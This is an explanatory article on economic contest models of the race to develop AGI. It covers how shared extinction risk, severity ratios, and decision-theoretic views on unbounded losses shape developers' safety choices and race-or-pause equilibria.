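# Extinction and unbounded losses in contest models of AGI development

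## Races in which everyone bears the catastrophe

In economics, a contest is a game in which rivals spend effort to raise their chance of winning a prize. Examples include lobbying, litigation, patent races and arms races. Since 2013, a small group of economists, philosophers and political scientists has used contest models to study the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. In these models AGI is the prize, and, unlike in ordinary contests, a player who hurries can cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction, that harms every player, including the careful ones.

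*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to get. Game theory is suited to explaining why two people who would both rather go slower both go fast.

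### Effort, prize and equilibrium

The players in these models are companies or states. Each chooses an effort, and a rule called the contest success function converts all the players' efforts into chances of winning. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) calls this function the basic building block of contest theory. The standard choice is named after the economist Gordon Tullock. In its simplest, proportional form, a player's chance of winning equals that player's share of total effort, so a player who puts in 3 units against a rival's 1 has a 75 percent chance of winning. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, apply this rule to AI developers, using the performance of each developer's system instead of effort.

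A more general version raises each effort to some power before taking shares. With a power of 2, efforts of 3 and 1 count as 9 and 1, and the leader's chance rises to 90 percent. The higher the power, the more a small lead is worth. In the limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and the highest effort wins outright. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models the AGI race as an all-pay contest. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races in which small leads count for more are usually more dangerous.

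To predict what the players will do, modellers look for a Nash equilibrium ("equilibrium" from here on), a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. For example, two players might compete for a prize worth 100 under the proportional rule, with each unit of effort costing 1. If both put in 5, each wins half the time and comes out 45 ahead on average. But a player who goes up to 17 while the rival stays at 5 wins about 77 percent of the time and comes out 60 ahead on average, so 5 each is not an equilibrium. The equilibrium is 25 each, where both players still win half the time but net only 25 on average. Both would prefer to put in 5 each, but neither can bring that about alone.

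### Adding a catastrophe

In the AGI models, the important cost of effort is danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, has players choose how loosely to restrain a risky technology. Looser restraints make it stronger in the contest, but past some threshold that nobody knows in advance, it destroys everyone. Polborn's historical case is the atomic bomb. In 1942 physicists in both the American and the German projects worried that a nuclear explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Had it done so, it would hardly have mattered whose bomb it was. (Polborn knew of no other contest paper in which effort changes the chance of a catastrophe as well as the chance of winning, though Jensen and colleagues had built such a model two years before.)

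Some notation will help. Let V be the prize, which the winner gains if no catastrophe occurs, and let q be the probability that the race ends in catastrophe. Let L be the shared loss: what every player loses in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. A player who survives but loses the race gets zero, and both V and L count from there. If p is a player's chance of winning given that no catastrophe occurs, then

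expected payoff = (1 − q) × p × V − q × L

minus whatever money the player spent on effort. Polborn fixes L at 1 and lets the value of the prize vary. Jensen and colleagues fix the prize at 1 and leave the loss free, as a "disaster cost" that each player pays. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, likewise gives ruin a separate cost, which falls on all players. Money aside, these are the same thing in different units, because the choices depend only on L/V, the severity ratio.

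*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game in which the loss is not shared. Two companies choose between safe steps, which move a company forward 1 unit, and unsafe steps, which move it 1.5 units. A company that has taken unsafe steps risks failure at the end, and failure wipes out only that company's winnings. A cautious company therefore has nothing to fear from a reckless one except losing the race. When the loss is shared, a company's own caution doesn't protect it from its rival's failure.

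For a player facing a shared catastrophe, background risk is the chance of extinction that remains whatever that player does. The player's own contribution is how much their choice changes q, given what the others do. Suppose two labs each have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and these risks are independent, as Jensen and colleagues assume in their base case. Then q is 19 percent. If one lab became perfectly safe, q would drop to 10 percent, so that lab faces a background risk of 10 percent and contributes 9 percentage points itself.

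Other ways of combining the risks give different answers. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player's choice alone determines q. If both labs choose a 10 percent risk, q is 10 percent. If one lab then becomes perfectly safe, q stays at 10 percent, but if it takes more risk instead, q rises.

Background risk can keep a firm in a race even if it would prefer that nobody raced. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains, according to UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit the firms whether or not they were in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

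### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Much of this literature goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared as a journal article in 2016.

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance fixes somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ. A large μ means that skill counts for a lot compared with cutting corners.
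2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. Capability helps, and so does every bit of safety the team skips.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels have no effect on the outcome.

Say team A has capability 0.8 and team B has 0.5. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, A wins and the chance of disaster is 10 percent. If B drops its safety to 0.3, B's score of 0.2 beats A's score of −0.1. The weaker team now builds the AI, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

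A team receives a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 1 − e if a rival does, and everyone receives 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter e is the teams' enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards another's victory as 40 percent as bad as disaster.

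The equilibrium is easiest to find when no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team shaves a small amount ε off its safety. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e, because a success pays 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a loser, and success comes with probability s. So the gain is ε × s × e/μ. Against that, the team has made disaster more likely by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost balance, and that gives

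s = μ/(e × n)

or full safety, s = 1, if the formula gives 1 or more. With μ = 1 and maximal enmity, two teams settle at a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams settle at one fifth, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halve the enmity between the two teams and they take full precautions.

The result that drew most attention is that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. For two teams with maximal enmity and μ = 1.5, the model's chance of disaster is 25 percent when neither team knows any capabilities, 50 percent when each knows only its own, and about 52 percent when both know both. A team that can see a rival just behind it has a strong reason to skip precautions.

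### What the zero leaves out

The model's most important assumption here is that every firm gets a payoff of 0 in a disaster, which means that a disaster takes away only the value of a successful AI project. Bova and colleagues remark that this payoff would also fit a milder disaster that led to a complete ban on the technology, so the model treats such a ban and human extinction as equally bad.

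A defender of the model can fairly reply that utilities have no natural zero, that Armstrong and colleagues say openly that they rescaled theirs, and that only the differences between outcomes affect what anyone does. Measured from the position of a team that loses the race but survives, as above, winning is a gain of e and disaster is a loss of 1 − e, so the severity ratio is (1 − e)/e. The shared loss is zero at an enmity of 1 and equals the prize at 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues plot only these two enmities, so in every race they plot, the loss from extinction is no larger than the prize.

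The model can represent a worse loss only as lower enmity between teams. A loss ten times the prize corresponds to an enmity of 1/11. Even a team that loathed its rival would have an enmity of about 0.001 if it dreaded extinction a thousand times more than it wanted to win. Armstrong and colleagues discuss enmity as a matter of rivalry, which trust, shared technology or merged projects could reduce, and do not separately consider how bad extinction would be.

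Some later models, including those of Polborn, Tan, and Jensen and colleagues, assign a separate loss to catastrophe. Others still set its payoff at zero, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, in which a disaster permanently reduces both firms' profits to zero. Fudenberg and Koh connect this to economists' work on the value of life, in which the gap between a person's present welfare and death determines how much risk of dying that person will accept in exchange for more consumption. A payoff of zero can therefore represent a serious catastrophe if the players stand to lose enough.

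In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race between AI labs in which a catastrophe wipes out every lab's commercial stake but does no further harm to their payoffs. A lab that loses the race keeps its ordinary business, and in Gan's main calibration the prize is worth three times that business, so the severity ratio is one third. Even so, the labs would do better by slowing down together. On Gan's scenario inputs, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule designed only to serve the labs' joint interest would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent. Zero may be a reasonable floor for a company's payoff, but the people who run the company have more to lose than it does.

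Suppose two labs each put in 1 unit of effort, at no risk, and each has an even chance of winning a prize worth V. If one lab went up to 4 units, its chance of winning would rise to 80 percent under the proportional rule, but suppose the haste would also bring a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe with loss L. Staying at 1 unit is worth 0.5V to that lab, while hurrying is worth 0.9 × 0.8V − 0.1L, or 0.72V − 0.1L. Hurrying is therefore worth more only if L is less than 2.2V.

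| Severity ratio L/V | Staying careful | Hurrying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50V | 0.72V |
| 1/3 (as in Gan) | 0.50V | 0.69V |
| 1 | 0.50V | 0.62V |
| 2.2 | 0.50V | 0.50V |
| 10 | 0.50V | −0.28V |

At L = 0 the gamble is a good one, and the other lab has the same reason to take it. If both hurry, and each adds an independent 10 percent risk, q is 19 percent and the odds of winning are back to even, so each lab expects 0.405V, less than when both were careful. But a lab that went back to being careful on its own would expect only 0.18V, so both keep hurrying.

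At L = 10V the lab rejects the same gamble, at least while its rival is also being careful. What is the race's equilibrium when L is far larger than V and the rival may already be rushing?

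## What it means to call extinction an unlimited loss

A severity ratio of 10 was enough to make a lab turn down a gamble while its rival was careful, but many people would say that 10 is far too low for human extinction. Some mean that the right figure is enormous but finite, others that extinction is infinitely bad, or that nobody should trade any chance of it for anything. People often treat these three claims as one, though they lead to different choices.

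### Four claims, one choice

Suppose a planner with no rivals can choose between two projects. The safe project is worth 1 for certain. The rich project is worth 100, but it carries a one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction, which would bring a loss of L.

The most modest claim is that L is very large but finite. The expected loss from the risk is then L divided by a billion, so the rich project is better as long as L is below about 99 billion. A planner who puts L at 1 billion accepts the project, because the expected loss is only 1. One who puts L at 1 trillion faces an expected loss of 1,000 and turns it down, but would accept it if engineers could cut the risk to one in 100 billion, which would lower the expected loss to 10.

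To call disutility unbounded is to say something about the whole scale of outcomes: each has a finite disutility, but there is no limit to how large it can be. A catastrophe that destroys a longer or more populous future can always be worse. This alone does not settle the choice between the two projects, since extinction still has some finite L. It does imply that for any risk, however small, some possible loss would be large enough to make the rich project a mistake. (Unbounded scales also allow gambles with infinitely many outcomes whose expected loss is not finite. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, blame the preferences behind such gambles and see nothing wrong with infinite utilities as such.)

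Infinite disutility is a stronger claim, because it makes a single loss, extinction, large enough to outweigh any finite benefit at any nonzero probability. A billionth of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so the planner rejects the rich project, and would reject it even if the chance of extinction were one in a trillion trillion. But a project with a 50 percent chance of extinction is also worth minus infinity, so the planner can't use expected utility to decide which of the two risky projects is worse.

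A planner who gives avoiding extinction lexical priority compares options first by their probability of extinction, and by anything else only if they tie. This planner also picks the safe project, however great the benefits of the rich one, but still prefers a one-in-a-billion risk to a 50 percent risk. If both projects carried the same risk, the planner would take the rich one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, has this form. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, applies it to a fantastic society that could gain one extra minute of happy life for one person. Maxipok forbids accepting any added risk of catastrophe for that minute, however small the risk.

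### The continuity axiom

Expected utility theory rests on a result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences satisfy four axioms, then some assignment of ordinary numbers to outcomes represents that person as maximising expected utility. One of the four is continuity. In Stefánsson's version it runs as follows. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C. Then there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, such that the person is indifferent between

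- B for certain, and
- a gamble that yields A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p.

Let A be the success of the rich project, B the success of the safe project and C extinction. If L is 1 trillion, the planner is indifferent between B and a gamble on A or C when the gamble's chance of extinction is about one in 10 billion. Such a probability exists for every finite L because, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) point out in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, any number between two others is a weighted average of them. So a planner can hold that L is huge, or that disutility is unbounded, and still satisfy continuity.

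Infinite disutility violates the axiom because the gamble is worth minus infinity at every p below 1, so it never equals the safe project's value of 1. Lexical priority also violates it, since any chance of extinction makes the gamble worse than the safe project and the planner is never indifferent between the two. The payoff formula in the contest models contains a number L. A player with lexical priorities has no such number, so modelling such a player takes a different kind of game.

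Continuity can look absurd when the gain is small. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered a choice between getting nothing and getting one cent along with a small chance of death. An axiom closely related to continuity requires a person to take the cent if the chance of death is small enough. Arrow granted that this may sound "outrageous at first blush", according to *The Foundations of Probability with Black Swans* (Chichilnisky 2010).

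The usual defence is that people take gambles like Arrow's every day, accepting a small risk of death for a gain as small as a penny. *Decision Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of people who say they would never stake their lives for $10 but would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that the defence shows only that people accept such risks, not that it would be unreasonable to refuse them. Chichilnisky describes experiments in which subjects are offered money to pick a pill at random from a pile that contains one deadly pill. Some agree if the pile is large enough, but others refuse however large it is.

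A person who often refuses small gains to avoid tiny risks can forgo a large total gain, while the total risk avoided may still be tiny. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that a choice can be reasonable once even if it would make a bad policy. That reply is weaker for a technology race, where developers face similar choices repeatedly. But a civilisation that accepted a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction a billion times would have a 63 percent chance of dying out.

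Another reply is that extinction destroys more than one person's death does. When someone dies crossing the road, their children and friends survive and other people's plans continue, whereas extinction leaves no one. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that a purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish dying alone from dying with everyone else, since their own life ends either way. Someone who cares about descendants does have a reason, because having children partly protects a family line against one member's death but not against extinction.

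Extinction is worse than one's own death, perhaps by a very large factor, but a large factor is compatible with continuity. If a person accepts a one-in-a-billion risk of death for a penny and thinks extinction is ten billion times worse, the same reasoning allows a risk of extinction of one in ten billion billion for a penny. To reject that trade, the person has to say that extinction is worse than death by more than any finite factor.

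An argument that goes back to the philosopher Larry Temkin puts pressure on that position. Imagine five outcomes, from a (excellent) down to e (disastrous), each a little worse than the one before. Suppose that between neighbours the ordinary trade-offs hold:

1. b is as good as a 90 percent chance of a and a 10 percent chance of c.
2. c is as good as a 90 percent chance of b and a 10 percent chance of d.
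3. d is as good as a 90 percent chance of c and a 10 percent chance of e.

We can now replace the c in the first gamble with the gamble that is just as good, and then replace the d inside that gamble in the same way. The resulting compound gamble is as good as b and includes a one-in-a-thousand chance of e. A longer chain makes the chance of disaster smaller but never zero. This is Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's repaired version of Temkin's proof. It assumes that swapping equally good prizes leaves a gamble's value unchanged, an assumption they call notoriously controversial. Stefánsson gets essentially the same result from weaker assumptions about trade-offs.

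Someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad must therefore find a break in the chain. If each step adds one death, the natural place for the break is the point after which humanity cannot recover, although nobody could say exactly which death that is. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suspect that the mistake is in the trade-offs between neighbouring steps, which look innocent but resemble the old puzzle of when a shrinking heap of sand stops being a heap. Stefánsson shows that one can block the argument without contradiction by setting a threshold below which outcomes count as catastrophic.

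So violating continuity is consistent, but whether it is rational is disputed. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defends every axiom of expected utility theory, including continuity, by arguing that people who violate them are open to a series of trades that leaves them where they started but with less money. Stefánsson finds it too extreme to say that no improvement, however large, could make up for any chance of catastrophe.

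### Where a finite number could come from

The lowest estimate of L counts only the lost prize. If extinction would be no worse for a lab than losing the race, its L is zero, as Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes at maximal enmity.

A higher estimate starts from the value people put on their own lives. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, imagines a society that can use an AI to make consumption grow by 10 percent a year, at the price of a yearly risk of killing everyone. Death counts as zero. Society should keep using the AI as long as

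v × δ < g

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American Jones puts v at 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, v × δ is 12 percent, which exceeds the 10 percent growth, and society should never switch the AI on. At 1 percent it should, until greater wealth has raised v to 10.

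How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption and v climbs slowly. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, taking a one-in-three chance of extinction, and becomes 55 times richer if it survives. When γ is 2, society stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent.

In a second model, the AI brings a single, immediate risk of extinction, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. Relative to a world without the AI, a successful AI adds value V, while extinction destroys L, the value of the lives that would have continued. The highest acceptable risk is then V/(V + L), so a cut-off of 4.9 percent implies a severity ratio, L/V, of about 19.

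| What a successful AI brings | Cut-off, γ = 1.01 | Cut-off, γ = 2 | Cut-off, γ = 3 | L/V at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% | 19 |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% | 13 |
| 10 percent growth, death rate halved | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% | 2.4 |
| Infinite consumption, death rate halved | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% | 2.3 |

When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption adds little to V. Longer lives add much more because they are measured in the same units as the lives at risk. The ratios are low for a loss as grave as extinction, partly because Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people disagree, and that their view could lead to stricter cut-offs.

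Two years later, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimated how much prevention is worth. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, about 180 times yearly consumption per person. This figure applies to small risks, and few people would accept certain death for $10 million. At this rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In Jones's baseline, the risk of extinction is 1 percent, and spending could in principle remove half of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk every year for a decade.

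That calculation counts only people now alive. Adding one future generation, as large as the present one, triples the loss and raises optimal spending to 29.5 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, again counting only people now alive. In a third of them, optimal spending was zero because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. A large L therefore doesn't justify action that barely changes q.

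### Future generations and AI successors

One extra generation is a modest allowance for the future. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years with a steady population of 10 billion, there would be 10 billion billion years of human life to come. A war that killed 99 percent of people, followed by a thousand years of recovery, would remove just under 8,000 billion of those years, and extinction would remove more than a million times as many.

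The people now alive account for very little of this total. If all 8 billion have 40 years left on average, their deaths would lose 320 billion years of life, and the whole future contains about 30 million times as many. Anyone who counts future lives equally with present ones will therefore have a far larger L than Jones's planner. L also has no obvious upper limit, because assuming a longer future or a larger population raises it further. In practice, this is how people come to treat the disutility of extinction as unbounded.

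Pettigrew allows that humanity might survive for a billion years with most people living in misery, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy. That possibility lowers the expected value of survival, and therefore L. Pettigrew argues that it could even make extinction the better bet for a sufficiently risk-averse chooser, then looks for weak points in that conclusion.

Another reason for a lower L is specific to AI. An asteroid that wiped out humanity would leave nobody to build a civilisation, at least for a very long time, but AI systems that wiped out humanity might build one themselves. Some utilitarians argue that if that civilisation contained as much value as a human one, human extinction would be a terrible tragedy for the 8 billion people who died but would not destroy the value of the long future. L would then fall by a factor of about 30 million on the figures above. If the AI civilisation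 were worth only half as much as a human one, L would fall by only half.

The argument depends on AI systems having lives that are good for them, or creating something else of value, and nobody knows whether they would. Someone who cares about humanity in particular can also reject it outright. But it does expose an ambiguity, because Bostrom defines existential catastrophe partly as the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, and flourishing AI successors would count as such life. A person could therefore give lexical priority to avoiding existential catastrophe and still accept some risk of human extinction.

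### When the prize is astronomical too

The severity ratio L/V can stay bounded even if L grows without limit, because the prize may grow as well. Suppose the future is worth F if AGI arrives safely, 0.9F if humanity survives without AGI, and nothing if humanity dies out. Relative to survival without AGI, the gain from success, V, is 0.1F and the loss from extinction, L, is 0.9F. The ratio is 9 whether F covers a century or a billion years, and a planner would accept up to a 10 percent chance of extinction in either case. If AGI instead brought only a fixed benefit, a longer future would raise L but not V, and the acceptable risk would shrink towards zero.

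Both patterns appear in Jones's model with γ at 2 and infinite consumption as the reward. If the AI only makes people richer, placing more weight on the future lowers the cut-off from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent and raises the severity ratio from 13 to 31. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off from 30.4 percent to 91.2 percent and lowers the ratio from 2.3 to about 0.1, because future people would live longer too.

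Consumption alone can have a similar effect if its utility has no upper limit. Jones finds that if γ is 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result he calls unappealing. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner who cannot eliminate the risk of extinction would often prefer not to develop AI that can replace all human labour. Only unbounded utility from consumption overturns that result in their model.

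The share of the future that a player expects a rival's victory to waste corresponds to enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The severity ratio is 999 if that share is a thousandth, but only one-ninth if it is nine-tenths. In the second case, the player has good reason to race, however large F is.

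## How a very large finite loss changes the race

A planner with no rivals and a severity ratio (L/V) of 99 would accept at most a 1 percent chance of extinction to win the prize, because V/(V + L) is 1/100. Rivals with the same ratio calculate differently because each bears the whole loss but has only a chance of the prize. A simple game, which is not a published model, illustrates how they behave.

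### A race in which all effort is dangerous

1. Each of n players chooses an effort x, and X is the sum of everyone's efforts.
2. If no catastrophe occurs, a player wins with probability x/X, the proportional rule.
3. Every unit of effort adds the same small amount, k, to the probability of extinction, whoever makes it. So q = kX.
4. Effort costs no money.

A player's expected payoff is then

(1 − kX) × (x/X) × V − kX × L

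which multiplies out to

(x/X) × V − k × x × V − k × X × L

One more unit of effort therefore costs the player k × (V + L), however much effort the others make. In return it raises the player's share of the total. If all n players are making the same effort, the share rises by (n − 1)/(nX), and each point of share is worth a point of V. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

V × (n − 1)/(nX) = k × (V + L)

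Since q = kX, this gives

q = ((n − 1)/n) × V/(V + L)

| Severity ratio L/V | Risk q, two players | Value of the race to each of two | Risk q, three players | Value of the race to each of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25V | 67% | 0.11V |
| 9 | 5% | 0.025V | 6.7% | −0.29V |
| 99 | 0.5% | 0.0025V | 0.67% | −0.33V |
| 999 | 0.05% | 0.00025V | 0.067% | −0.33V |

So a worse loss does slow this race. Two players who care only about the prize run a 50 percent risk of extinction, while two who think extinction is 99 times as bad as the prize is good run a 0.5 percent risk. Once L is large, doubling it roughly halves q, so q approaches zero as L grows.

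The expected loss, q × L, rises towards ((n − 1)/n) × V as L grows, even though q falls. With two players, it is 0.45V at a severity ratio of 9 and 0.495V at 99, and it never exceeds half the prize. Players take less risk when the loss from extinction is larger, but each unit of risk hurts them more, and the two effects almost exactly offset each other.

In the limit of a very large loss, the expected loss in a two-player race equals each player's expected winnings, so the race is worth nothing to either of them. With three players, it is worth −V/3 to each. If all three had agreed to make the same tiny effort, each could have expected V/3 at almost no risk.

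A player who expects a loss from racing can still do worse by dropping out. Suppose there are three players, the severity ratio is 99, and one player drops out while the other two keep their effort unchanged. The player who leaves avoids only the third of the risk that came from their own effort and gives up any chance of the prize, so their expected payoff falls from −0.33V to −0.44V. It falls further, to about −0.5V, once the other two adjust, because each races harder with one fewer rival, which raises the risk.

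With two players, the outcome of dropping out depends on whether the rival sees it. If the rival continues at the same effort, the player who left expects a payoff of −0.25V. If the rival sees the withdrawal and believes it, the rival needs only a tiny effort to win, and the risk nearly disappears. The player who left would then expect to lose only V/400. A larger L shrinks this loss, although each player would still prefer that the other drop out.

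Adding players raises q towards V/(V + L), the highest risk the lone planner would accept. The planner would get the whole prize for taking that risk, whereas each of a hundred players gets only a hundredth of the prize.

The risk that players take depends on how large they believe L is. If two players believe L is 9V when it is actually 99V, they will run a 5 percent risk, and each player's true expected loss will be about five times the prize. The same problem arises if the players are right about their own losses but the rest of the world has more to lose than they do.

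### When one player fears extinction more

Now let one player have a loss of L₁ and the other a loss of L₂. A unit of effort costs them k(V + L₁) and k(V + L₂). Under the proportional rule two players' efforts are in inverse proportion to their costs, so

q = V/(2V + L₁ + L₂)

and player 1 wins with probability (V + L₂)/(2V + L₁ + L₂), if there is no catastrophe.

Suppose L₁ is 99V and L₂ is 9V. Then the risk q is about 0.9 percent, and the more fearful player wins only 9 percent of the time. The risk is much closer to the 0.5 percent for two fearful players than to the 5 percent for two bolder ones, because the bolder player has little reason to hurry when the rival is moving slowly.

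The bolder player expects a payoff of 0.82V, where V is the value of the prize, and the more fearful player expects −0.81V. Dropping out would leave the fearful player slightly worse off, at −0.82V. The fearful player would do much better by convincing the rival that extinction is as bad as the fearful player believes. If both players' losses were 99V, the fearful player's expected payoff would rise to just above zero.

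The size of these effects depends on the contest rule. If the rule squares each effort before taking shares, small leads count for more, and two players with a severity ratio of 99 run a risk of about 1 percent instead of 0.5 percent. The larger omission is that any effort in this game, however small, can win. Real AGI presumably takes some minimum effort, which may carry its own risk.

If the minimum effort carries a 5 percent risk, a player who could build AGI without competition would expect to get 0.95V − 0.05L, which is positive only if L is below 19V. Two players with L = 99V would both prefer that nobody built it, and neither would build it alone. But a player with L = 9V would go ahead, and a rival with L = 99V would then face a risk of at least 5 percent instead of 0.9 percent. At 5 percent, the rival's expected loss is about five times the prize. The least fearful player able to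 make the minimum effort therefore matters much more than when there is no minimum.

The game also gives players no way to improve safety without slowing down, and it assumes that everyone knows k and both losses. A player who believes that their own k is close to zero will see little danger in their effort, whatever L is.

### States that either race or pause

In the effort game, a larger loss always slows the race a little more but never stops it completely. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a finite loss can stop a race between two states altogether. The two states compete to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at virtually all economically relevant work, and each must either race or pause.

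A state that wins safely gets 1, a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and both get −C in a catastrophe. When W is 1, the loser of a safe race gets nothing, so C equals the severity ratio. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers put the chance of disasters on this scale at 10 percent or more.

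Racing also makes a state faster. This advantage is more decisive when σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, is smaller. If σ is 0.1 and two states are equally capable, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82 percent of the time.

If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 because it gives an even chance of a safe win. Racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), so pausing is better once C is above about 1.6.

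If the rival races, a state that pauses still wins 18 percent of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is 12.3 percent, so its expected payoff is 0.18 − 0.123C. If both race, the risk is 15 percent and each state's expected payoff is 0.425 − 0.15C. Pausing against a racing rival is therefore better only if C is above about 8.9.

The second threshold is so much higher because joining a race that the rival has already begun adds only 2.7 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, while starting to race against a pausing rival adds 12.3.

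Both states race when C is below 1.6, and above 8.9 both pause whatever they expect of each other. Between those values, both racing and both pausing are equilibria. At C = 5, each state expects a payoff of 0.5 if both pause and −0.325 if both race, but a state that stopped racing on its own would do worse, at about −0.43. Roussel and colleagues call this region "Trust" because the outcome depends on what each state believes the other will do.

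If one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, the same formulas imply that the leader will pause even against a racing rival when C is above about 1.4. The laggard will race against a pausing leader unless C is above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. Above 3.6, the only equilibrium is for both to pause, so a C of 5 would be enough to end this race even if neither state trusted the other, though it would not end a race between equals.

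One might expect that as the risk from racing shrinks, it would take an ever larger loss to deter anyone from racing. In this model it doesn't:

| Risk if a racing state wins | Chance of winning by racing alone | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 0.6 | 21.3 |
| 15% | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 62% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 1% | 52% | 3.8 | 4.2 |
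| Close to 0 | Close to 50% | 4 | 4 |

Both thresholds approach W/(2σ) − 1, which is 4 here. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state can gain speed only by giving up safety, at a fixed rate. A state that takes very little risk therefore gains very little speed, and the ratio between the two approaches a constant.

The result would change if a shortcut gave a large advantage at a tiny risk. Suppose that it still raised the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent but brought only a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe. A state would then need a C of nearly 400 to turn it down even if the rival was pausing, and the required C would grow without limit as the risk shrank toward zero. Nobody knows which of these trade-offs AI developers face. It probably varies by precaution, since skipping a slow but nearly useless test adds much less risk than skipping one that would have caught a dangerous problem.

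Two states that "pause" in this model still split the chance of winning, so a pause amounts to developing superintelligence with perfect safety. Under a real moratorium, nobody would win while it lasted. If a pausing state had no chance of the prize, a state that broke the moratorium alone would be sure to win, and deterring it would take a C of about 5.7 instead of 1.6. And if a state's rival was already racing, pausing would leave the risk at 15 percent, so no loss would be large enough to make pausing worthwhile.

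Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived C is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration on catastrophic AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. (Two of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.) But people who have become more worried about AI may think a catastrophe is more likely, not that it would be worse, and these are different changes in the model. Compared with racing at a 15 percent risk, racing at a 30 percent risk, with the extra speed that goes with it, makes a joint pause easier to keep but a race much harder to leave.

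### Labs that can lose only their own business

In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent when the labs race and 5.8 percent when they follow a common rule. The size of the loss can't explain this difference, because the labs have only their own commercial stakes to lose in both cases.

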